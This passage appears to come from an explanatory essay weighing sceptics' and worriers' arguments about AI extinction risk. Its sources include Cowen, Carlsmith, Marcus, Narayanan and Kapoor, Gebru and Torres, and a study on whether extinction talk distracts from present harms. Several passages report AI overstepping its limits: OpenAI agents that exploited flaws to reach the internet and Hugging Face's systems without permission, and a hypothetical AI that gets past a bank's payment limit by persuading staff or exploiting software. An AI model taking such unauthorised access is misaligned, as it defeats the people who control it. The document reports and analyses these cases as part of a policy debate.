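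Alexander's own rule has a similar problem. He says someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. But if they apply this rule separately to extinction, permanent loss of control without extinction, and a good outcome, the probabilities add up to 150%. So neither side can get an estimate from ignorance alone, which supports Alexander's wider point that Cowen has to argue for a low number if he wants one.

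The best defence of Cowen is probably that he was proposing a rule for making decisions, not estimating the risk. He invokes Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, and Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can predict future knowledge without already having it. On this view, a society facing a future it can't foresee should distrust long abstract arguments, carry on with what has worked, and fix problems as they appear. Cowen doesn't object to alignment research and has funded some through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. He doesn't treat uncertainty as comforting either, and told the DeepMind audience, "If you're agnostic, you ought to be worried."

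Someone who had followed this rule since Gutenberg would have done very well, accepting vaccines, railways and electricity. They would also have accepted leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but people later noticed the harm and banned them. The rule works when people can repair the damage, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they could repair the damage from superintelligence. Cowen also doesn't keep to his agnosticism consistently. In the 2023 essay he predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, and in 2026 he still thought that strong AI would probably be good on balance. These are forecasts about the effects of a radical technology, and he has little to base them on except the record of earlier ones. His position therefore depends on the base-rate argument, and on whether AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for that argument to apply.

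### What stopping would cost

Cowen's second argument is that nobody can choose to keep things as they are. He imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land safely. He answers that everyone is leaving the ground anyway, because the long calm is ending with or without AI. People might as well get something in return, he argues. For example, AI could help with other existential risks, and it might also rescue public finances. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) includes a description of one of his talks that calls AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis.

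Delaying advanced AI could also prolong other risks. Suppose all other threats to humanity's survival add up to 0.1% a year, and that advanced AI would remove them. A ten-year delay would then add about one percentage point of risk, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that. Alexander thinks a good alignment team with plenty of time could lower it by twenty points, which would easily justify the delay. If the risk from AI is less than 0.01%, as LeCun estimates, a delay could not lower it by enough to make up for the added risk.

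Cowen also worries about rival countries. He asked in 2023 whether Americans would prefer to wait and get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he dismissed international agreement as unrealistic when countries couldn't even make the UN work or end the war in Ukraine. He made the same case in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, a March 2026 column in The Free Press. According to its summary, the government may be tempted to slow AI down, but America's enemies won't slow down.

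This is a strong objection to America stopping alone. Even Alexander gives talks with China only a 15% chance of producing a well-designed pause. But the objection doesn't show that winning the race is worth anything. The winner's nationality matters only if the winner can control what it builds, which Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody yet knows how to do. Cowen's argument about rivals therefore can't be a reason to think the risk is low, because it relies on the risk being low.

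Cowen also objects on political grounds. According to the episode description he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a danger that is far from certain. A treaty with inspections and chip licences would do both.

### Half a percentage point of growth

Unlike many people who expect AI to become powerful, Cowen doesn't expect it to cause explosive economic growth. In the talk that New Savanna describes, he estimates that AI will raise growth from about 2% a year to about 2.5%, with "human bottlenecks" limiting the effect. That is enough to cut the time an economy takes to double from 35 years to 28, but growth would be much faster if machines did everything.

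Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which the United States took about 40 years to make the best use of, but he thinks laws, habits and organisations will still slow it down. Speaking at DeepMind, he said some people he knew at Anthropic expected the great rebuilding to happen within a year or two, and called this "very, very, very wrong". Regulators will probably keep demanding trials on real patients even if a computer can simulate them, and countries adopting AI will want human advisers to reassure them. He therefore expects plenty of jobs, many of them running experiments or gathering data for AIs. Fortune (2026) reports that in May he predicted AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment.

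In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) explain why other economists disagree. As long as machines need people for some essential tasks, those people limit how fast output can grow. Once machines can do every task better, extra computers and robots can replace extra workers, and output could grow about as fast as the stock of computing power, which they estimate grows 20 to 30% a year. They also expect competition to gradually remove Cowen's bottlenecks, because a company that keeps slow human decision-makers will lose business to one that doesn't. In Cowen's account, people stay involved because other people insist on it. Which of them is right may depend mostly on how far the law and customers' preferences can protect human jobs from cheaper competition.

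Even if Cowen is right about growth, that is weak evidence about extinction. Slow adoption gives people more time to notice problems and keeps AI dependent on them, which Pinker counts as a safeguard. But an economy-wide average can hide very fast change in the places that matter most. AI companies use their own models without waiting for hospitals or planning departments, and METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic came from a period of ordinary economic growth. A dangerous system would only need to become capable in one place, without first spreading through the rest of the economy.

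### The demand for a formal model

In a 2023 interview on Russ Roberts's economics podcast EconTalk, Cowen said worriers needed to make a more convincing case. He wanted them to publish a formal model, as climate scientists do, so that other researchers could examine and debate its assumptions.

The off-switch game and Alex Turner's theorems about power had already formalised parts of the argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had gone further in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), where he broke the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones held. The first three steps were that it would become feasible to build powerful AI agents by 2070 (65%), that people would have strong reasons to build them (80%), and that safe ones would be much harder to make than unsafe ones that still looked attractive (40%). The last three were that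 some of the unsafe ones would seek power in damaging ways (65%), that this would grow until humanity had permanently lost power (40%), and that the result would count as an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Cowen could fairly say that Carlsmith's probabilities are guesses. The 40% for the fifth step comes from Carlsmith's own judgment, whereas a climate model calculates warming from physics and can be compared with a century of measurements.

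Growiec and Prettner's paper looks more like what economists call a model. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for all of humanity, and ask how much extinction risk the planner would accept in exchange for faster growth and how much it would pay to reduce that risk. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if it couldn't eliminate the risk. The main exception arises if they assume that a person's well-being can rise without limit as they get richer, because enough growth can then outweigh the danger.

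A simplified example shows why this matters. Let life at today's living standards be worth 6 and death 0, and suppose AI would make everyone fifty times richer. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that every doubling adds the same amount, the richer life is worth 6 + ln 50, or about 9.9. The gamble is worthwhile if the chance of survival times 9.9 is more than 6, so the planner would accept up to a 39% risk of extinction. Now suppose instead that well-being can never go above 7. Even unlimited wealth would then justify a risk of at most about 14%. Two planners who agree on every fact about AI could therefore make opposite decisions because they disagree about how much extra wealth improves well-being.

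Growiec and Prettner's model meets only half of Cowen's demand. It can be used to calculate how much avoiding a given risk is worth, but Growiec and Prettner supply the probability of extinction themselves. Nobody can derive that probability from well-tested laws, because nobody has such laws for minds more intelligent than human ones. Cowen's agnosticism also implies that any model claiming to do so would be unreliable, so it is hard to see what worriers could publish that would persuade him. Still, writing down the steps, as Carlsmith did, lets critics point to the number that seems wrong.

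### If you believe it, buy puts

Cowen's best-known challenge to worriers is that if they really expect a catastrophe, they should bet on it in the financial markets. He repeated it in August 2026 in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, after the science writer Tom Chivers had objected. Chivers mostly expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which makes betting against shares a terrible idea. He also sees some risk that AI kills everyone, in which case the same bet would be "pointless".

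Cowen replied that worriers could keep their shares and buy puts as insurance. A put is a contract that lets its owner sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays out only after a severe fall. Suppose a share in a fund that tracks the whole market costs $100, and a put to sell it at $70 any time in the next year costs $1. For $5,000 a worrier gets 5,000 puts. If the market halves, each put is worth $20 and the worrier collects $100,000. If the share stays above $70, they lose the $5,000. Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year this way and, if nothing happens, treating the money as the price of a mistaken insurance policy.

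In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen answers the objection that the end might come without warning. One critic thinks AIs will already control all infrastructure by the time any human worries about a takeover, but Cowen points out that this critic is a human who is already worried. He argues that if evidence of danger builds up, through cyberattacks for instance, other investors will notice it too, and prices will fall well before the end. He finds it absurd for worriers to believe that they can see the danger coming but hardly anybody else ever will. Anyone who bought the puts with savings and then died suddenly would have lost nothing, since they wouldn't have lived to spend the money. He also dismisses the podcaster Rob Wiblin's objections, saying that if worriers can't tell which shares would fall, the risk can't be very systemic, and if they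 don't know when, they can buy new puts every year.

The political commentator Matthew Yglesias replied on 10 September in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026). He recalls that the investment advice worriers gave him was mostly optimistic. They told him to buy Nvidia, which made him money, and to take a job at Anthropic for the shares, which he didn't do. Some recommend contracts that pay out if the whole market rises quickly. Yglesias explains that worriers believe AI will transform the world and that this might kill everyone, but that the first belief matters far more to an investor. The people who should bet against AI are those who think it is a bubble. He does find it "a little embarrassing" that worriers' views aren't easier to tell apart from optimists'.

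Cowen doesn't accept owning AI shares as evidence that someone believes in extinction risk. Shares pay a normal return on average even to people who bought them for the wrong reasons, so he thinks only bets against the market, such as put options, show what someone believes. He has a point, because owning Nvidia shares shows a belief about demand for chips, not about extinction. But worriers believe both that demand for chips will be strong and that AI could cause extinction, and whether puts are a good idea for them depends on how they expect events to unfold.

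| What happens | AI shares | Puts on the whole market |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes the economy boom and people stay in control | Large gain | Lose what they cost |
| AI causes visible disasters and the market crashes | Probably a loss | Large gain |
| Companies run by AI prosper while people gradually lose control | Gain, as long as the owners keep their rights | Lose what they cost |
| AI kills everyone with little warning | Worthless | Worthless |

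Puts help only in the second case. Yudkowsky expects something close to the fourth, so he has little use for them. Christiano and others who expect many survivable failures first have more reason to listen to Cowen, but even for them puts may not be worth buying. At the prices in the example, puts break even if there is a 5% chance each year that the market halves. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of extinction over ten years and thinks such a crash would come first in half of those cases. That adds up to only about half a percentage point a year. To make up the difference, they would also have to expect many lesser disasters or value money much more highly in a crisis.

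Cowen suspects that worriers don't bet against the stock market because deep down they know AI won't be that bad. But plenty of people feared nuclear war in the 1960s without doing so, and it would be odd to conclude that they weren't afraid. *The end times portfolio is long*, a 2024 essay reposted in Climateer Invest's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), mentions that worriers can also act on their belief by spending more now and saving less.

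People can also bet on extinction directly if the worrier gets the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. That amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed at 2% above inflation, the deal was good for him if he put the chance of extinction by 2030 above roughly 35%. He was willing to bet, but a bet this small is a weak test of his beliefs.

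### What interest rates say about extinction

If many people thought as Yudkowsky does, they would all want to borrow and few would want to lend, so interest rates would rise. Economists have a standard rule for how far:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, the return that would persuade someone to lend a dollar instead of spending it today. The rate rises with ρ, people's preference for having things sooner, and with δ, the yearly chance of extinction, because lenders may not survive to spend the repayment. The last term is the growth of consumption per person, g, multiplied by γ, which measures how much people dislike consuming unequal amounts at different times. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less need of an extra dollar then, and will only lend for a higher return.

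A 10% chance of extinction over ten years, or about 1.05% a year, adds about one percentage point to r. With impatience at 0.5% and γ at 1, the rule gives these rates:

| What people expect over the next ten years | δ | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes little | 0 | 1.5% | 2% |
| Cowen's extra half point of growth | 0 | 2% | 2.5% |
| 10% chance of extinction, ordinary growth | 1.05% | 1.5% | about 3% |
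| Safe AI and explosive growth | 0 | 20% | 20.5% |
| 95% chance of extinction, ordinary growth | 26% | 1.5% | about 28% |

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used a rule of this kind in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). EMH is the efficient markets hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. They noted that both explosive growth and likely extinction would push real interest rates up, so a low rate is evidence against either being close. Long-term real rates were low at the time, and they concluded that investors expected neither outcome in the next thirty years. Anyone who disagreed could try to profit by borrowing at long-term rates or betting against long-term bonds. If the real yield on a new thirty-year bond rose from 2.5% to 3.5%, for example, the bond would lose nearly a fifth of its value. As with Cowen's puts, the bet pays only if other investors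 come to share the fear while there is still time to collect.

At the end of 2025, inflation-protected US government bonds paid a little under 2% a year above inflation over ten years and about 2.5% over thirty. These rates are inconsistent with a market that expects near-certain extinction or explosive growth within a decade. They fit Cowen's modest forecast well. But they can't rule out a 10% risk, because a one-point change in the other terms could offset its effect. If impatience is zero and people expect growth of 1%, a ten-year rate of 2% leaves one point for δ, the annual risk of extinction. The thirty-year rate is even less informative about this decade, because a risk of 1.05% a year that lasted ten years and then vanished would add only about 0.35 points to it.

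Thirty-year real rates did rise by about one percentage point between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. This does not show a sudden fear of extinction, because heavy government borrowing and central banks' bond sales could explain the rise just as well.

Interest rates also may not reflect beliefs about AI. Most investors have probably never estimated the chance of extinction, and the worriers who have don't own enough to move the market for government bonds. Fear of AI can also push rates down, because people who expect to lose their jobs may save more and people who expect turmoil short of extinction tend to buy the safest bonds. It is also uncertain whether people save less when they expect to die. The economist Joel Slemrod reported in 1986 that Americans had tended to save less in years when nuclear war seemed closer, which suggests that they do. But an American of about sixty already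 has roughly a 1% chance of dying within a year, and many go on saving for their children. Extinction would kill the children too, but few people plan their savings with that in mind.

Cowen's trust in markets is also hard to reconcile with his agnosticism. If nobody can foresee the effects of a great technology, bond traders can't either, and their calm offers little reassurance. He could answer, following Hayek, that a price combines the knowledge of millions of people and is a better guide than any one of them. This argument works well for wheat, where a farmer knows about the rain and a baker knows about demand. But it isn't obvious who has such knowledge about superintelligence apart from the people building it, who disagree with each other.

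## Critics who say extinction talk is exaggerated and hides present harms

Cowen is hopeful about AI on the whole, but other sceptics think it is already hurting people and that extinction is the wrong danger to talk about. They disagree with one another about much else. Gary Marcus thinks today's systems are too unreliable to trust and too limited to take over. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their book *AI Snake Oil*, expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but to take decades to change society. Timnit Gebru, Émile Torres, Emily Bender and others see the fear of extinction as the product of an ideology that suits the AI companies.

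### Marcus on why people would survive

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus replied on 10 September that Cooper didn't need to worry about that. But he thinks at least some of the companies really do believe AI could kill everyone, and finds it terrifying that many people there have found reasons to keep building it. He had made a similar complaint in 2023, when he signed the letter asking for a six-month pause but not the one-sentence statement on extinction. Some of the people who signed that statement were building such systems themselves, and CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) quotes him asking them, "why are you working on this at all?"

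Marcus argues that even if superintelligent machines wanted to take over and nobody could unplug them, somebody would still have to explain how this leads to the death of every last person. He says he has never seen a worrier do so with any sophistication. He expects superintelligence eventually, but doesn't believe any machine wants to take over now or will want to soon. He thinks worriers imagine a war between people and machines without knowing how wars work, and that they underrate people. He likes Yudkowsky and Soares's book as science fiction and as a call to take AI risk seriously, but finds its account of how everyone dies weak.

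Killing everybody would be hard. A disaster that killed 99.9% of people would leave about eight million alive, scattered over every continent. So anyone estimating P(doom) should probably give literal extinction a lower probability than a takeover. But most worriers would still call it an existential catastrophe if machines ran the world and only eight million people survived. The survivors could also die out later without anyone planning it, as the animals in Aaronson's example did.

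Disaster could also come without a war. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen argues that the danger is the power superintelligence would give to whoever has it, including easier ways to make terrible weapons. He thinks many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. Marcus's doubts about machines' motives don't count against this danger, though his faith in people's ability to survive still does.

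He has underestimated language models. In 2021 he said that they were "not actually the right solution" for trustworthy general AI and that the problem of their producing toxic text would never be solved, according to the Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021). A year later he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Since then, LLMs have been used to write software commercially and have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He deserves some credit, though, for long recommending that neural networks be combined with software that follows exact rules. Mathematicians could trust the Riemann proof because software of this kind checked every line.

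Marcus was also closer to the truth about toxicity. Companies have reduced it a great deal, but in July 2025 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours (AI Futures, *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*). In October 2026 Marcus warned that AI will cost lives and that letting the companies police themselves leaves infrastructure exposed (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). Many worriers want much the same regulation as he does.

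Marcus's harshest criticism is that a decade of "Doomer" talk has made things worse. He writes that whenever worriers shout about extinction, investors give the AI companies billions more, and that the resulting concentration of power is highly dangerous. The timing alone doesn't show that the talk caused the investment, since investors were also looking at products that sold. He adds that no safety research sponsored by worriers has led to a working solution to the core problem. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with that last point, which is one of their reasons for wanting a ban.

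### Narayanan and Kapoor on capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can stay in control of, and they expect its largest effects to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean minor. The essay came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years, and readers have treated the two as rivals since.

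Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use those products, and organisations and laws change to fit them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt the workshops around them. Early figures on AI use looked similar. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. A year after OpenAI released models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day, according to the pair's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025).

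The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. Its main example was medicine, where it cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The figures are so far apart that the surveys must have asked different doctors or different questions.

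The group argues more convincingly that slow adoption by hospitals hardly matters to its scenario, which depends on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies, at least, already use their own models without waiting for the rest of the economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor make separate arguments about safety and speed, and they say a reader can accept either one without the other. The safety argument depends on the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. According to dkalish in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who fear superintelligence expect more capable models to become more powerful, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume they will.

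Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that what they call control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". For example, a bank might use an AI to prepare payments, with software that won't release more than $500 until a member of staff approves. A cleverer AI would prepare payments faster and make fewer mistakes, but the limit would stay at $500. As long as the limit holds, the bank is safe even if the AI has bad aims.

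The AI could get past the limit by talking the staff into approving bad payments or by finding a flaw in the bank's software. Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable prediction that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They predict the same for forecasting world events, where the best AI systems have since roughly caught up with professionals. Their forecasting prediction could still be right, but only if AI improves little from here.

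In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found flaws that gave them access to the internet and to Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had granted them. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, but OpenAI was still testing these agents internally. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the damage was limited and that society coped, which is what they mean by resilience. Even so, the break-in is hard to square with the idea that control isn't difficult, because a more capable system gained power that its owners hadn't granted.

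Other critics object to the word "normal". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. AI Futures compares its own forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. AI Futures also answers the claim that "superintelligence" is incoherent by citing a 2017 spoof, which uses the same reasoning to conclude that no machine can be larger than a person, because size has no single definition either.

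Narayanan and Kapoor's view of self-improving AI has shifted. In September 2025 they said their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the limits on its power lie mostly outside the system. They thought researchers were nowhere near building such AI, and conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine learning conference that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, but added that he wasn't very worried about it (Narayanan 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*).

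In November, Narayanan and Kapoor founded a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani, partly to measure how close AI is to improving itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep rising quickly, but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results outright. This is compatible with METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic, since AI can speed up coding and experiments even if it can't run a research project alone. If agents start producing research that experts accept, self-improvement will look much closer, and Narayanan and Kapoor's calm about it will depend on their main argument, that the limits outside the system will hold.

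STABL also proposes easing some of the bottlenecks that slow AI's benefits, for example by finding ways to speed up clinical trials if they hold up new drugs. This is sensible, but in their framework slow institutions also give society time to adapt. Reformers would have to work out which delays protect people and which only cost them money.

### The ideology called TESCREAL

Some critics of AI also object to calling it a "normal technology". Watters (2026) did so in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators. The label can sound like advice to get used to AI, and many AI ethics researchers think people should refuse some uses of it altogether.

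The best known of these researchers is Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of LLMs (she says Google fired her). In that paper, she and co-authors including the linguist Emily Bender called LLMs "stochastic parrots" because they string words together by probability without reference to meaning. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argued that the race to build AGI and the fear of it both come from one family of movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL.

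| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to improve human bodies and minds. |
| Extropianism | Technology can overcome ageing, death and most other limits. This was a branch of transhumanism in the 1990s. |
| Singularitarianism | Machines cleverer than people will cause a sudden break in history, and people should prepare for it or bring it about. |
| Cosmism | Intelligence should spread through space and remake it. |
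| Rationalism | People can learn to reason with fewer errors. Here it means the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. |
| Effective altruism | People should do the most good they can with the resources they have. |
| Longtermism | Improving the very distant future is a top moral priority. |

Gebru and Torres trace these movements to the eugenics of the early 20th century, which also aimed to produce better humans. They say the movements promise paradise if AGI goes well and extinction if it goes badly, and that both stories make the builders of AGI seem like the most important people alive. They also argue that nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything, so they would rather companies built systems with a defined purpose.

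Longtermism shows most clearly why the critics worry about neglect of the living. Bostrom estimated in 2013 that the Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, would then be worth:

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

By this calculation, reducing the risk by an amount too small for anyone to detect is worth a hundred million lives. Someone who took this literally could justify neglecting almost any present suffering.

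But the case for worrying about AI doesn't need longtermism. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people alive today is equivalent, in expectation, to 80 million deaths. And where an idea comes from doesn't decide whether it is true. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, did go on to lead Britain's Eugenics Society, but this has no bearing on whether a robot would disable its off switch. The same reply applies to *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), in which Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's arguments about AI to the science fiction of the 1990s and call it a scandal that this dream still shapes the debate. The idea of an intelligence explosion is also older than that, since I. J. Good described it in 1965.

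The label also groups people who want opposite things. It covers both Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and enthusiasts who want to build it as fast as possible. Gebru and Torres reply that the two camps share their basic assumptions about how important AGI will be. They do, but on whether companies should be building AGI, Yudkowsky is closer to Gebru and Torres than to the enthusiasts. The label doesn't explain Hinton's worries either, because he came to them by another route.

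The TESCREAL account is more convincing as history. Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, and several people who built the leading AI companies read the same books and went to the same conferences as the worriers. Outsiders have good reason to ask whether such a small group has checked its shared assumptions.

A separate claim from the one about ideology is that extinction talk serves AI companies, which the science writer Philip Ball argues most bluntly. A summary of Ball in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. But the story is older than the industry, and Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's versions predate ChatGPT by years.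 Sceptics have discounted some worriers because they work at AI companies and others because they never have. It is fair to ask whether the companies also use the fear to win investment or favourable regulation, but their motives wouldn't settle how large the risk is.

Bender hasn't changed her view of the technology. In *The AI Con* (2025), quoted by Voices of VR, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna write that "'AI' is a marketing term". That is still somewhat useful as a warning to buyers, but "stochastic parrot" is now a poor description of what the systems can do. A machine that merely imitated the look of a proof would fail a checker that accepts only valid steps, and LLMs now pass such checks on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for over a century. This doesn't settle whether LLMs understand what they write, but a system can do damage without understanding in Bender's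 sense.

Evidence that LLMs are capable doesn't refute the ethics critics' warnings about bias, surveillance and the working conditions of data labellers, because those warnings never depended on LLMs being stupid. But forecasts of near-term harm have also failed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI hadn't manipulated elections in the way many people had predicted, while the mental health problems of some chatbot users surprised most observers.

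### Does extinction talk crowd out other harms?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether such talk distracts people from present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, about 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

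The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

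The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If extinction talk distracts people from present harms, the headlines should also have lowered their ratings of those harms. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without a correction, chance alone could easily have produced three or four apparent effects.

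| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
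| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to a distraction effect, although only one of them is clearly more than chance. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in the second study, just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The third study was larger and didn't reproduce that fall, and its margin of error allows for a fall of only about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Whatever they had read, people also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

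This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers care less about bias or misinformation. But people saw the headlines once and answered straight away, whereas real coverage goes on for years. A rating scale also lets people worry more about everything, while legislators and foundations have to divide limited time and money between issues such as superintelligence and facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists what the experiments leave open, including funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

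There is less evidence about institutions, and it is mixed. A House of Lords committee has warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, though it said catastrophe couldn't be ruled out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) reports this, and adds that rich countries' interest in future suffering can accompany ignorance of actual suffering in poorer ones. However, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 both regulates AI that screens job applicants and requires developers of the most capable models to assess large-scale risks. This shows that a legislature can address present harms and large-scale risks together, though one law doesn't refute the claim that extinction talk is a distraction. A proper test would measure how regulators' time and donors' money shifted as extinction talk increased. This would be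 difficult partly because donors who fund work on extinction, many of them effective altruists, might never have funded work on bias.

Discussing extinction might be worthwhile even if it causes some distraction. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, criticises the *Nature* editorial for ignoring a basic safety rule: the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be to be safely ignored. He suggests commercial flying as a crude standard, with about one serious accident in ten million flights. LeCun's upper limit for extinction, 0.01%, is a thousand times higher. A sceptic who wants to drop the subject therefore needs far more certainty than one who merely thinks catastrophe unlikely. Under this rule, anyone could demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster, but Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. Ball would say those experts are the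 problem, but to dismiss the risk under Price's rule, he would have to be almost sure that they are all wrong.

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* records an older exchange about whether extinction talk distracts from present harms. Alexander had compared that claim to saying that climate change already causes wildfires, so nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100. A reader, Eugene Norman, objected that future warming is more of the same process, while nothing guarantees that narrow AI leads to superintelligence. His objection was a good one when a program for screening job applications had little in common with anything worriers feared. It is weaker now that companies use the same general-purpose models to run chatbots, screen applicants and power agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

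### What responsible sceptics concede

The philosopher Dan Williams is a sceptic who thinks many of his fellow sceptics have made bad arguments. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes what he calls the superintelligence perspective, the view that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far better than the best people at almost everything, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. He doubts all of this, partly because predictions of sudden, unprecedented change usually fail.

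But Williams thinks responsible sceptics have to stop calling today's models stochastic parrots or fancy autocomplete, and accept that they can do many things critics said they couldn't. Sceptics also shouldn't confidently predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall, or assume that the human mind contains something no machine could ever reproduce. Bender fails this test, as did Marcus in 2022, but Williams counts Narayanan among the responsible sceptics.

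He then asks sceptics for two larger concessions. The first is that worriers might be right, because he knows of no decisive reason for doubt, and that governments should take that possibility seriously. The second is that the best sceptical arguments are about the speed and scale of change, not its direction. If a worrier expects superintelligence in three years but it takes ten times as long, it would arrive in thirty years, when most people now under fifty will still be alive.

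Thirty years would allow time for a lot of safety research, and time for the slow institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on to adapt. The perspective Williams describes also covers only what AI will be able to do, not what goals it will have. A sceptic could accept it and still believe, as LeCun does, that engineers will be able to keep such machines under control.

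## What surveys of AI researchers show

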